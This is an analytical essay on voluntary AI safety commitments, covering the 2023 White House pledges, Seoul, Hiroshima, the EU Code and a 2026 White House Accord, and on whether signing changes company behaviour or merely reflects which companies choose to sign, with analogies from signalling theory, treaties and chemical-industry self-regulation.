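# Who signs stricter voluntary AI safety commitments, and whether signing changes what companies do

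## The commitments AI companies have signed, and how to tell selection from effect

Voluntary AI safety commitments are published promises by AI companies about how they will test, protect and release their models. A voluntary regime is a set of these promises that companies can legally decline to join. The best-known regimes are the commitments the Biden White House announced in July 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, the reporting framework from the G7's Hiroshima process, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed in September 2026.

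The regimes differ a good deal in what they demand, and companies differ in which ones they sign. Finding out which companies sign the stricter ones is easier than finding out whether signing changes what they do. A careful company may sign because it is already careful, in which case it would have behaved much the same without signing.

### What the regimes demand

| Regime | Date | Who could join | What signers promise | Who checks | Penalty |
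|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023; second round September 2023 | Companies that the Biden administration brought in | Eight practices, including testing models for dangerous abilities, guarding unreleased models and reporting publicly on new ones | Nobody named | None named |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024; more signers by February 2025 | AI developers that agreed terms with the British and South Korean governments | To publish a safety framework with risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above them | Nobody named | None named |
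| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | February 2025; Version 2.0 June 2026 | Organisations in eligible countries | To follow an 11-point code of conduct and publish a yearly report on it | The OECD, for completeness only | Removal from the OECD's public list |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | Any provider of general-purpose AI models | Practices on transparency, on copyright and, for the most advanced models, on safety and security | The European Commission, under the EU's AI Act | None for declining; the Act's duties apply either way |
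| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | September 2026 | Companies that train and deploy the most advanced models | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | The auditor that each company hires, and its own board | None |

An outsider could test some of the promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the 2023 commitments, but hardly anyone could test others. The testable promises include red-teaming (deliberate attempts, by staff and outside experts, to make a model do harm), limits on who may handle unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Companies also make vague promises, such as building AI that helps with society's greatest challenges. Fortune (2023) noted that some of the promises called for outside oversight without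 any detail on who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

Compliance is harder to score because it is unclear which models some of the promises cover. Where a promise mentions particular models, it applies only to generative models more powerful than the current industry frontier, and the text gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of models they would have to exceed. If the frontier is fixed at July 2023, nearly every leading model since then is covered. If it moves as companies release better models, a new model is covered only if it is more powerful than all those already released, and a company that always trails the leaders could keep several of the promises by doing nothing. The wording suggests the fixed date but is not conclusive.

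The second of the eight promises commits companies to setting up or joining a forum that develops shared safety standards. Within a week of the July announcement, four of the signers (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that works on safety practice. It is hard to tell whether the commitments led to the forum. Four large companies are unlikely to agree on a new association in a few days, so the plan was probably under way before anyone signed. But the talks with the White House may have prompted the plan, in which case the commitments deserve some credit.

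The Seoul commitments go further than the 2023 promises on one point: signers agree not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard can keep its severe risks below set thresholds. Each signer undertook to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on which model capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards, by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), available in AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, a company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, checks how close its models come to them, and explains how it will keep the risk below them. The company picks the thresholds itself, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, though it should pick them so that people can assess whether a model has crossed them. The text also condenses all eight of the 2023 promises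 into one sentence, as current best practice, so Seoul signers take on the older list too, in less detail.

Participants in the Hiroshima framework mostly promise disclosure. The *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), consists of questions about risk management, incident reporting and similar practices, and it drew 25 reports in its first round. Under the submission rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check only that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question, and that its links work. They do not assess whether the answers are true. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list for acting inconsistently with its own report, but somebody else would presumably have to discover the discrepancy first.

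Of these commitments, the European Code is the most closely tied to law. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts wrote it to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, and companies that don't sign must show compliance some other way.

The Accord of September 2026 is the shortest of the texts, at one page plus a page of signatures. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that "Super intelligence" in its title means AI in general, which is how the Trump administration prefers to use the term. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump told reporters it was "morally binding". The signers added deadlines in December, but the pledges remain voluntary, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says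 AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

### No single ladder

Different groups created these regimes for different purposes, and nobody designed them as levels of a single scale. White House officials secured the 2023 promises as a stopgap until regulation arrived. The G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor an existing code of conduct. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the Accord to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who started thinking about it at a state dinner the week before the signing. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) recounts that he then sent a draft round before the lunch at which the companies signed. The OECD says that taking part in its framework does not amount to compliance with, or equivalence to, any other.

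Any ranking therefore depends on which demand one cares about. Seoul is stricter than the Accord on halting, since none of the Accord's controls includes a risk level at which a company must stop. The Accord is stricter on audits, because its signers agree to an outside auditor, whereas a Seoul signer only has to explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks, "if at all". That advantage is uncertain, though, because the Accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight, a weakness that Wheeler (2026) singles out in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*. An auditor restricted to a narrow scope may find less than an outsider without that restriction. The step from the 2023 commitments to Seoul comes closest to a clear increase in strictness, because the later text repeats the earlier promises and adds to them.

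The table is also incomplete. In August 2026, US officials and AI companies agreed on another voluntary framework, for government review of the most advanced models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework's text remains private. Outsiders therefore cannot rank it.

### What "tier" can mean

A tier is a level of commitment, with higher tiers demanding more. People divide commitments into tiers in three senses, and a claim about "companies in the higher tier" can be true in one sense and false in the others.

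In the broadest sense, a tier is a whole set of commitments, and a company reaches a higher tier by signing the Seoul commitments as well as the 2023 ones. Most comparisons of companies use this sense, and it has all the problems with ranking just described.

A single regime can also have tiers, in the form of optional parts. The EU Code has three chapters. Transparency and Copyright are open to every provider of general-purpose models, while Safety and Security concerns only the few companies with the most advanced ones. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. That chapter covers the gravest risks, and most of the smaller signers have no models it would apply to. So a company that signs only this chapter can take on more safety obligations than a smaller company that signs all three.

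The remaining sense refers to steps within a single company's safety framework. In its framework, a company might commit to guarding a model's weights more tightly and filtering its answers once the model gives a novice real help in making a dangerous pathogen, and to not releasing the model beyond some further point. The company climbs these tiers as its models improve, whether or not it signs anything new. These steps also limit what an observer can infer from membership of a strict regime, since a company could sign the Seoul commitments and then set its thresholds so high that no model reaches them for years.

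### Partial adherence

Many companies don't fully adopt a set of commitments, and each way of falling short leaves a different kind of evidence. A company may sign only some of the commitments, carry out only some of those it signed, or sign them all and weaken them later.

Signing part is visible from the first day. Anyone can read in the Commission's list that xAI took one chapter and declined two.

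Partial compliance is much harder to see. A company might sign all eight of the 2023 promises, red-team its models thoroughly, and never set up rewards for outsiders who report flaws. To find this out, someone has to check the promises one at a time, and often can't tell a practice the company lacks from one it keeps quiet about. Loose drafting also makes compliance hard to judge. The 2023 signers agreed to mark AI-generated images and sound, but only in systems introduced after they had developed a marking tool, and the text sets no deadline for developing one. A company without such a tool two years later may have broken its promise, or may still be working on it.

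Readers can tell that a company has weakened its safety approach only if they have the old version. Under the Seoul text, companies' approaches "may evolve", provided that they publicly disclose the change and their reasons. A company that loosens its thresholds and explains why has arguably complied with the letter of what it signed. Reasonable people will disagree, case by case, about whether it has kept the commitment in a sense that matters to the public.

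### Separating the effect of signing from selection

Suppose, in an invented example, that a research group scores AI companies from 0 to 100 on their safety practices. Companies that signed a set of voluntary commitments average 70, and those that didn't average 40. This gap alone doesn't show that signing raises a company's score by 30 points, because companies with better safety practices may have been more likely to sign.

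Now suppose one could somehow learn that the same signers, had they not signed, would have scored 62. Signing then moved them from 62 to 70, which is 8 points. The other 22 points, from 40 to 62, separate two groups of companies that would have differed with no regime at all. In general:

observed gap between signers and non-signers = effect of signing + selection gap

70 − 40 = (70 − 62) + (62 − 40)

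30 = 8 + 22

The effect of signing is the difference between what a signer does and what it would have done had it not signed. The selection gap is the difference between signers and non-signers that existed before signing or would exist without it.

The equation is always true because it only subtracts the unseen 62 and adds it back, so every real dispute is about the size of that number. Suppose the 70 and the 40 stay the same. If the unseen number is 40, signing accounts for the entire gap. If it is 70, signing had no effect. If it is 75, signing made the companies 5 points worse, perhaps because it eased scrutiny of them, even though the public still sees signers 30 points ahead.

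The selection gap can also be negative. Weak performers may be the keenest to join because they gain most from being grouped with better ones, a tendency known as adverse selection. If signers would have scored 30 without the regime, but signing lifts them to 40, the same score as non-signers, an observer will see no gap and wrongly conclude that the regime had no effect.

A score based on public documents can also mislead. The 2023 signers promised to publish reports on their new models, so a scorer who reads those reports may credit signers with practices that some non-signers also follow but never write about. Some of the 8 points would then measure disclosure, which is valuable in itself but different from safer conduct. Signing may also change the companies that do not sign. If non-signers copy the standards that members of the Frontier Model Forum develop, their score of 40 is higher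 than it would have been without the regime, and the gap understates what the regime achieved.

### What can stand in for the missing number

No one can observe the 62, because no one can rerun the same year with the same staff, rivals and models but without the company signing. Researchers have to estimate it from something they can observe, and they have three main options.

The most obvious evidence of what signers would have done without signing is their record from before they signed. Suppose the signers in the example scored 60 the year before they signed, and over the same period the non-signers rose from 38 to 40. If the signers would also have risen by 2 points, they would have reached 62 without signing. The estimate is only as good as that assumption. Companies that sign may already be improving faster than the rest, in which case the estimate wrongly counts progress they would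 have made anyway as an effect of signing. The estimate can also be too low. A company that knows it will sign in the summer may change its practices in the spring, so its record from before signing already includes part of the effect.

AI companies often have little record from before they signed. Several of the 2023 promises concern models more powerful than any then on the market, so no company had a history of keeping or neglecting them. The Accord presents the opposite problem, because some of what it asks for was already underway or promised. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had already promised to. A signer that has an outside auditor in January 2027 might therefore have had one even without signing.

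Researchers can also compare signers with non-signers of similar size, with similar products and a similar earlier record. This can work well in an industry with thousands of firms, but there are few at the frontier of AI, and most of them have signed something. For the Accord, the natural comparisons seem to be Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. Both companies had already joined the 2023 commitments, the Seoul commitments and the EU Code, so comparing them with the six signers could show, at most, what the Accord adds for companies that had already joined all three.

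The remaining approach uses staggered joining dates. If one company signs two years before another, the two can be compared during those years, when the later signer hasn't signed but is known to be willing to eventually. A gap between them then owes less to willingness, and more to the signature, than a gap between a signer and a company that never signs. Companies have joined the AI commitments at different times. Seven made the White House commitments in July 2023, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records eight more in September. Sixteen organisations joined at Seoul in May 2024, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that others had followed by February 2025.

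The White House rounds, however, came less than eight weeks apart, which leaves little time for a difference in practice to appear or be measured. The two rounds also included different kinds of company. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed in July, while the September round included Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, which mainly sold software to other firms and government agencies. Companies also partly choose when to join. The July signers may have been keener on the promises than the September signers, or the White House may only have contacted them earlier.

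## The view that signing identifies companies already willing to comply

One view is that signers and non-signers differ almost entirely because of which companies choose to sign. Careful companies sign because they would have to change little to keep the promises, and careless companies don't sign. If so, signing could still be useful, because outsiders could use it to identify careful companies.

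### How a signal separates careful from careless

The theory comes from labour economics. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who can't tell before hiring how productive an applicant will be. In its example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2. A unit of education costs the first group 1 and the second group a half, and it makes neither group more productive. The employer pays 2 to applicants with at least y* units of education and 1 to the rest. Less productive workers skip education if 2 − y* is below 1, and more productive workers get it if 2 − y*/2 is above 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2. The employer then finds that educated workers produce twice as much, and an observer might wrongly credit the schooling.

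The result depends on the difference in cost. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

Suppose a reputation for care is worth 4 to an AI company, through sales, recruitment and goodwill from regulators, and a reputation for carelessness is worth 0. A careful company can carry out a set of safety commitments and have an outsider verify them at a cost of 2, because it already does most of the work and pays mainly to document it. A careless company has to build the practices from scratch, which costs 6. The careful company gains 2 by signing and the careless one would lose 2, so only the careful one signs.

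Without verification, signing doesn't separate careful companies from careless ones. Suppose a signature alone costs either kind of company 0.5, for lawyers' time and a few meetings. If outsiders took every signature as proof of care, a careless company would gain 3.5 by signing, so it would sign too. If half the companies are careful and outsiders realise that everyone signs, they can only treat a signer as an average company, and a signature is then worth 2. That is still more than it costs, as long as outsiders assume that any company that refuses is careless.

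| Choice | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out verified commitments, when outsiders trust the result | 4 − 2 = 2 | 4 − 6 = −2 |
| Sign an unverified promise, when everyone signs | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 | 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
| Refuse, when outsiders assume the worst | 0 | 0 |

Outsiders already knew that half the companies were careful, and they learn nothing more from the signatures. All the companies would be better off if none signed, because each would keep the average reputation, worth 2, and save the 0.5. But any company that refused alone would be worse off. Spence found the same outcome in the job market, where employers can keep requiring a qualification that every applicant obtains, even though they learn nothing from it about any applicant. A voluntary AI regime that nearly every leading developer has joined may be in the same position.

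### What a stricter tier adds

Suppose the regime keeps its unverified tier and adds a verified one, which costs a careful company a total of 2 and a careless one 6. A careful company can now go from 1.5 to 2 by moving to the verified tier, provided outsiders understand that only a careful company would find the move worthwhile. A careless company would go from 1.5 to −2, so it stays. Once the careful companies have moved, outsiders conclude that any company left in the unverified tier is careless, so signing at that tier is worth nothing, even though the text of the commitment hasn't changed.

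The upper tier may stay empty if enough companies are careful. If three quarters are, an unverified signature is worth 3 and leaves each signer with 2.5, which is more than a careful company would get from verification. With these numbers, careful companies have a reason to join the upper tier only while fewer than 62.5 percent of companies are careful. A strict tier should therefore attract signers more easily in an industry that outsiders distrust.

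The difficulty of the tier also matters. Suppose verified commitments cost a careless company three times what they cost a careful one. A tier that costs careful companies 1 and careless companies 3 would tempt some careless companies to join, and a tier that costs them 5 and 15 would attract nobody. Only tiers that cost a careful company between about 1.3 and 4 separate the two groups. Spence made the same point about education. If people can buy it only in large units, there may be no amount that separates more productive people from less productive ones, even though it costs the more productive people less. Within the workable range, a harder tier sorts companies no better than an easier one and costs careful companies more.

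Unverified promises can still be informative if those who make false ones stand to lose enough. *Reputation and institutional certification as complementary trust mechanisms* (Kido and Ohtsubo, 2026) examines 960,029 eBay listings of Pokémon cards, whose sellers could describe a card's condition for free, pay an independent company to grade it, or make no claim. Free claims were associated with higher prices when the seller had a good reputation, and sellers tended to pay for grading when the card was valuable. In the paper's model, a seller with a good reputation has more future business to lose by lying, so buyers can trust the seller's word up to a certain card value. In the AI example, a careless company would stop signing unverified promises if it expected to lose more than 3.5 from being exposed.

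An AI company that breaks its word is much less likely to be exposed, though. An eBay buyer can inspect the card when it arrives, but an AI company's customers rarely see how it guards its model weights. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, classes public commitments to test AI models as "tying hands", which means the company suffers if it backs down. It contrasts these with sunk costs, such as investment in testing facilities, which a company pays from the start. Most of the AI commitments are the hand-tying kind, so how well they separate companies willing to comply from the rest depends on whether anyone catches those that break their word.

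### Promising what one would do anyway

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explained in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* why good compliance may not be evidence that commitments work. They were answering scholars who had noticed that states keep most of their treaties with little threat of punishment and had concluded that enforcement matters little.

They reply with a hypothetical school board member who supports cutting music budgets. She attends concerts in her own district, where orchestras have lost 75 percent of their rehearsals, and in a district without cuts. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, without considering that her own district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose what they commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

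Downs and colleagues therefore look at an agreement's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They suggest estimating depth from conditions at signing or from the trend beforehand, and admit that both methods are crude. Several well-known treaties look shallow by this standard. The first SALT agreement on nuclear arms froze the number of land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and SALT II allowed total weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Some later arms treaties required deep cuts without providing for enforcement, but the Soviet system was collapsing at the time, so it is hard to say what would have happened without them.

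AI companies have at least as much say over what they promise. Meta's chief executive drafted the 2026 Accord, and its signers were already doing some of what they promised in it. Each Seoul signer sets its own risk thresholds. A company could keep all of these promises and barely change anything, so a compliance score is not very informative unless we also know how much each promise differed from what the company already planned to do.

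Downs and colleagues think deep agreements can still change behaviour if members punish violations heavily enough. In their illustrative model of two countries cutting tariffs, threatening two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut above about 37 percent. They also suggest limiting membership to states that will seldom be tempted to cheat, so that members can set a higher standard. This supports having a small, strict tier of commitments, even if the companies that join are those that needed it least.

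### Screening at the door

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tested the idea on Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty, under which countries promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. The data covered up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Among countries that eventually signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent over roughly the four years before signing. Even long before that, future signers restricted payments less often than countries that never signed. The IMF's procedure explains part of this pattern, because its officials usually pressed a country to remove its restrictions first and urged it to sign afterwards.

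Comparing countries with similar economies doesn't fully solve the problem, because a government's belief in open markets affects both whether it signs and how it behaves, and nobody can measure that belief directly. Von Stein therefore estimated the decision to sign jointly with the later behaviour of signers and non-signers, which allowed the same unmeasured causes to influence both. On these estimates, selection accounted for 31 to 95 percent of the apparent effect of signing in a standard model. Signing still reduced the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in a country's first year without them, but had almost no effect after that. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) dispute the method and find a larger effect.

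Von Stein concluded that qualifying for Article VIII takes enough effort to keep out governments that wouldn't comply. But willing governments may also stay out, because the IMF can't oblige anyone to sign. Signing is therefore stronger evidence that a government is willing to comply than not signing is that it's unwilling. If the same were true in AI, outsiders should not infer much about how careful Microsoft or Amazon is from its absence from the Accord.

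But AI companies face nothing like the IMF's entry requirements. According to the European Commission, any provider can join the EU Code by having a senior executive sign a form and emailing it in. That is much closer to the signature that costs 0.5 than to years of dismantling currency controls. Von Stein's finding would apply better to a regime that made companies demonstrate their safety practices before admitting them.

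Corporate climate pledges are a closer parallel, since companies make them voluntarily and in public. *Firm Commitments*, a study of companies around the world, found that companies that pledged to cut carbon emissions tended to have lower emissions than those that didn't. Companies with the most ambitious pledges also tended to have lower emissions, while those that most needed to cut were more resistant. This fits the screening view well, including its prediction about stricter tiers. The companies that pledged also cut their emissions afterwards, which screening alone doesn't explain, though they may already have been planning the cuts.

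### What outsiders gain from sorting

If signing reliably identified careful companies, it would be useful even if it didn't change what any company does. A hospital could choose a careful supplier, an engineer could choose a careful employer, and investors could allow for the risk of an expensive accident. If customers moved to careful companies, the average AI model in use would become safer.

Regulators could also use signatures to decide which companies to inspect. Suppose five of ten companies are careless and a regulator can inspect only five. If it picks at random, it will on average inspect two or three of the careless ones. If all the careful companies have signed a commitment and none of the careless ones have, it can inspect the five non-signers and reach every careless company. The EU already treats signing as information about a company. According to the European Commission's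 *General FAQ*, signers benefit from "increased trust", and the Commission will focus its enforcement on whether they follow the Code. But some of that trust is misplaced if careless companies can sign as easily as careful ones.

Sorting companies also has limited value for safety. An employer can avoid most of the harm a poor worker would do by not hiring them, but people who avoid a careless AI company's products may still suffer if someone uses its model to make a pathogen.

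### Whether signing sorts on care

Whether a company signs may depend on its size or public visibility rather than how careful it is. Suppose a reputation for care is worth 4, and meeting a regime's demands costs 1 for a large company with its own compliance department but 5 for a small one, however careful either is. The large company signs and the small one doesn't. Similarly, if few people have heard of a company, a reputation for care may be worth only 1 to it, so it won't pay 2 for verification even if it is very careful.

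Companies may also sign to reduce their legal exposure. The Commission offers signers of the Code more predictability and less paperwork under the AI Act, which is worth more to a company with a large European business. That company's lawyers might recommend signing regardless of what its engineers think about safety. In the eBay data, sellers with weaker reputations were slightly more likely to pay for grading, which suggests that a strict tier may also attract companies that need to overcome distrust.

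These differences also complicate comparisons within a regime. The July and September signers of the White House commitments were in different businesses. They also signed different terms, because the White House changed its definition of the covered models between the two rounds, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

Supporters of the screening view can reply that outsiders can see a company's size and fame and allow for them. Spence called fixed, visible traits "indices", and showed that the same signal can mean different things in groups with different indices. If every famous AI company signs a commitment, outsiders can't use the signature to tell which of them are careful, but it could still be informative among obscure start-ups where only some sign. Supporters can also point out that if signing separates companies by size, it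 is still sorting them. That would make signatures less useful to customers, but it wouldn't show that signing had changed anyone's behaviour.

Companies that improve in order to join are harder to explain on this view, because the regime caused those improvements. For Article VIII, von Stein answered that future signers had behaved differently long before they signed, and that some countries brought restrictions back afterwards, which would be odd if they had removed them to build a lasting reputation. Most AI companies' records are too short for the same check.

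The signalling example also allows for commitments to change how companies behave. If customers and regulators came to value verified safety practices at 7, regardless of which company carried them out, a careless company would gain 1 by adopting them at a cost of 6. The commitments would then improve companies' practices more, and signing would be a weaker sign that a company was already careful. Downs and colleagues' argument suggests that this might seldom happen under a voluntary regime, because companies that face a cost of 6 have good reason to bargain for easier terms before they sign.

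## The view that signing shields weak performers

A company that would find real safety commitments expensive may still be willing to sign ones that nobody checks. On this view, voluntary commitments attract companies that want to hide weak safety practices, and signing then reduces the pressure on them to improve. If so, signers may start out less careful than non-signers, and signing could leave them less careful than they would otherwise have been.

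Much of the evidence comes from Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that the main trade association of US chemical manufacturers created in 1989. Five years earlier, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* reports that favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Industry polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. An accident at one company therefore hurt them all, and the association required every member to adopt the programme.

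### Why weak performers want to join

Companies that couldn't earn a good reputation alone benefit most from sharing one. King and Lenox expected heavy polluters to join Responsible Care more often because campaigners, courts and regulators were more likely to pursue them. Membership protected them because, after an accident, they could say that they had followed the industry's accepted practice. Heavy polluters also had the most to learn from other members, so some may have joined to improve.

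In the earlier AI example, an average reputation was worth 2 and signing subtracted 0.5. Suppose outsiders can partly judge a company that doesn't sign, so a careful non-signer has a reputation worth 3 and a careless one has a reputation worth 1. They can't tell signers apart, so if every company signs, each has the average reputation. A careless company gains 0.5 by signing (2 − 0.5 − 1), while a careful one loses 1.5 (2 − 0.5 − 3).

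But weak performers need some careful companies to stay in the group. If only careless companies signed, outsiders would eventually notice, and the signature would be worth nothing. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the used-car trade, where buyers who can't spot a bad car won't pay full price for a good one, so owners of good cars stop selling.

*The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) suggests why careful companies might sign. Companies such as Dow and DuPont had so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation that they probably kept Responsible Care going even though others were using them as cover. In the example, suppose the regime would collapse if a careful company left, and keeping it alive is worth another 2 to that company. The company then gets 3.5 by signing and 3 by leaving, so it signs.

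The membership of Responsible Care partly fits this account. King and Lenox found that companies were more likely to belong if they polluted more than their size and line of business would predict, or if they were large or well known. But members may have looked dirtier only because they reported their emissions more carefully. King and Lenox also found no sign between 1991 and 1996 that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving, as they would in a market for lemons.

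### What outsiders can't see

King and Lenox compare a common standard to a "smoke screen". Without a common standard, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn from the differences. One company might publish its accident record while another only bought advertisements. Once both adopt the same code, they look more alike, even if neither has lied.

Signing can shield weak performers only if outsiders can't observe how companies perform. But a company that performs well can't always set itself apart by publishing its own record. Lenox points out that outsiders may have nothing to compare the figures with, and that campaigners may target the company because it has disclosed more. An AI company that publishes a frank account of its model's failures could face the same problems.

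Even public data may not show customers which members perform badly. US chemical plants had reported their toxic releases to the government since 1987, but the reports covered chemicals of very different toxicity and didn't include how much each plant produced. To tell which companies did badly, King and Lenox had to weight each chemical by its danger and compare plants of similar size and type, which few customers would do.

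In AI, outsiders can test a released model and read a company's safety framework, but they can't easily see how well the company guards its model weights or what it does with a model before release. Signing should therefore do more to shield a company with poor security than one whose released model readily gives dangerous answers. The leading AI companies are also few and famous, so they can't go unnoticed among many others as a chemical company could, though most people who know a company's name don't know how careful it is.

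Strict wording won't stop weak performers from signing, because an unchecked promise to halt a dangerous model requires nothing extra of a company until it has a model it ought to halt.

### Less effort after joining

A company may also do less once it has joined, which economists call moral hazard. Suppose it can spend 1 on safety and get an improvement in reputation worth 1.5. On its own, it gains 0.5. If it shares a reputation equally with nine other companies, it receives a tenth of the improvement, or 0.15, and is better off saving the money. Lenox adds that a whole group's standards can slip in this way. A member that follows common practice can use that as a defense in court, even if common practice is getting worse.

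The evidence that Responsible Care members slackened their efforts is weak, but there was also no sign that they cut emissions faster than other chemical companies.

Some members may engage in symbolic adoption, taking on a code's outward form without changing the practices it refers to. King and Lenox note that this can come from naivety as well as deception. Organisations often set up the offices and procedures expected by courts, insurers and investors, who then tend to trust the organisations without inspecting their work. An AI company might sincerely appoint a head of safety and publish a framework while its engineers keep releasing models much as before.

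Responsible Care left plenty of room for signing to shield weak performers. It listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. One code required "ongoing reduction" of waste, which a company could arguably achieve by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year, and a member of the association's board described the association's approach to slow members as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The Seoul commitments leave similar room because companies choose their own risk thresholds.

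But not every member treated the programme as a formality. In *Industry Codes of Practice*, Nash describes research by Howard and colleagues at 16 mid-sized chemical companies. All 16 began auditing the safety of the firms that transported their chemicals, but they differed in what else they did under Responsible Care. Some said it had changed little beyond making them document what they already did, and others used it mainly for publicity. Other companies involved product managers and designers, and a few committed significant resources to it. An average across members would hide these differences.

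### What the power to expel members does

Adverse selection doesn't appear in every voluntary programme. Lenox summarises a 2003 study with Jennifer Nash that compared four trade-association programmes, covering more than 4,000 US firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. Dirtier firms were more likely to join in at least one programme, and cleaner firms were more likely to join in another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that didn't comply, while the less successful ones did not. Lenox offers expulsion only as a possible explanation.

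A weak performer that expects the association to expel it has less reason to apply, because it would go through the effort of joining and get little protection in return. The threat of expulsion can therefore improve the membership even if the association rarely expels anyone, as long as companies believe that it would.

Nash describes four codes in these industries, probably the same four. The chemical distributors' association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing an outside review of their environmental policies, and later expelled nine more for refusing on-site audits. The chemical manufacturers' association, which ran Responsible Care, said it had never expelled anyone, though some companies reportedly resigned under pressure to improve. The textile association made its code optional, and about a third of its members adopted it.

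In every case, the distributors expelled a company for refusing a review, not for doing badly in one. That may be enough to deter a company with something to hide. But the distributors refused to publish the expelled companies' names, so customers and neighbours could not easily learn from the expulsions.

The codes also differed in other ways, and four programmes are too few to isolate the effect of expulsion. Chemical manufacturers were already auditing their distributors, many of whom wanted a single set of checks instead of separate demands from each supplier. The textile firms that adopted their code tended to sell to brands such as The Gap and Levi's, which had their own codes. Cleaner firms might therefore join a programme because their business partners care about performance, whether or not the programme expels anyone.

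If expulsion does matter, most AI regimes have little protection against adverse selection. Of those compared earlier, only the Hiroshima framework includes removal as a penalty, and a company removed from the OECD's list would lose little beyond its place there.

### Heading off the law

Companies may also sign voluntary commitments to prevent a stricter law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) quotes a technical director at the US home appliance makers' association who thought the only way to avoid regulation was "to move faster than the government".

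In one model, companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers see the cuts and decide whether to organise and lobby for a stricter law, which takes time and money. If they do, the companies lobby against them. Companies can therefore prevent a campaign by cutting enough pollution that consumers no longer find a stricter law worth lobbying for.

As a simplified example, suppose a strict AI law would be worth 10 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 6. If companies do nothing, the public campaigns, wins and is left with 4. If companies voluntarily adopt measures worth 5, the law would add only another 5, which is less than the cost of campaigning, so the public doesn't campaign. The public ends up with 5 instead of 4, and the companies avoid the law.

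The cost of campaigning can't be too high or too low. If it were 12, the public would never campaign, and companies wouldn't have to offer anything. If it were 1, companies would have to offer measures worth more than 9 to prevent a campaign, and they might prefer to fight the law instead.

Some evidence suggests that the threat of regulation produces real improvements. Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 toxic chemicals that US law did not regulate at the time, and found that total emissions of them fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. Emissions were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups. They used membership as a measure of how likely regulation was, and allowed for the possibility that pollution itself leads people to join.

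Under the conditions that Maxwell and colleagues set out, pre-empting a law leaves both companies and consumers better off than a political fight would, which counts against the shield view. Pollution control may still end up further from the ideal amount than it would have under the law, but consumers save the cost of the fight.

However, the model's result depends on voluntary measures being binding, as they would be if a company had built them into its factory. AI commitments don't meet this assumption, because a company can promise safeguards and never introduce them. Suppose the public believes it has received measures worth 5 and so doesn't campaign. If companies carry out none of those measures, the public gets 0 instead of the 4 it would have got by campaigning.

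It is hard to establish whether voluntary commitments have delayed or prevented AI regulation. A long wait for regulation after the 2023 commitments would be consistent with that, but the legislature might have passed nothing anyway. The EU Code is a weaker example because companies signed it after the EU had passed the AI Act.

### Safety-washing and the defenders' reply

Critics call some AI companies' pledges safety-washing, a term modelled on greenwashing, because they think the pledges make the companies look safer than they are. Campaigners complain that companies take credit for signing and then fail to follow through. Wheeler objects that companies define the scope of their own oversight under the 2026 Accord, which raises a similar worry about promises that are not yet due.

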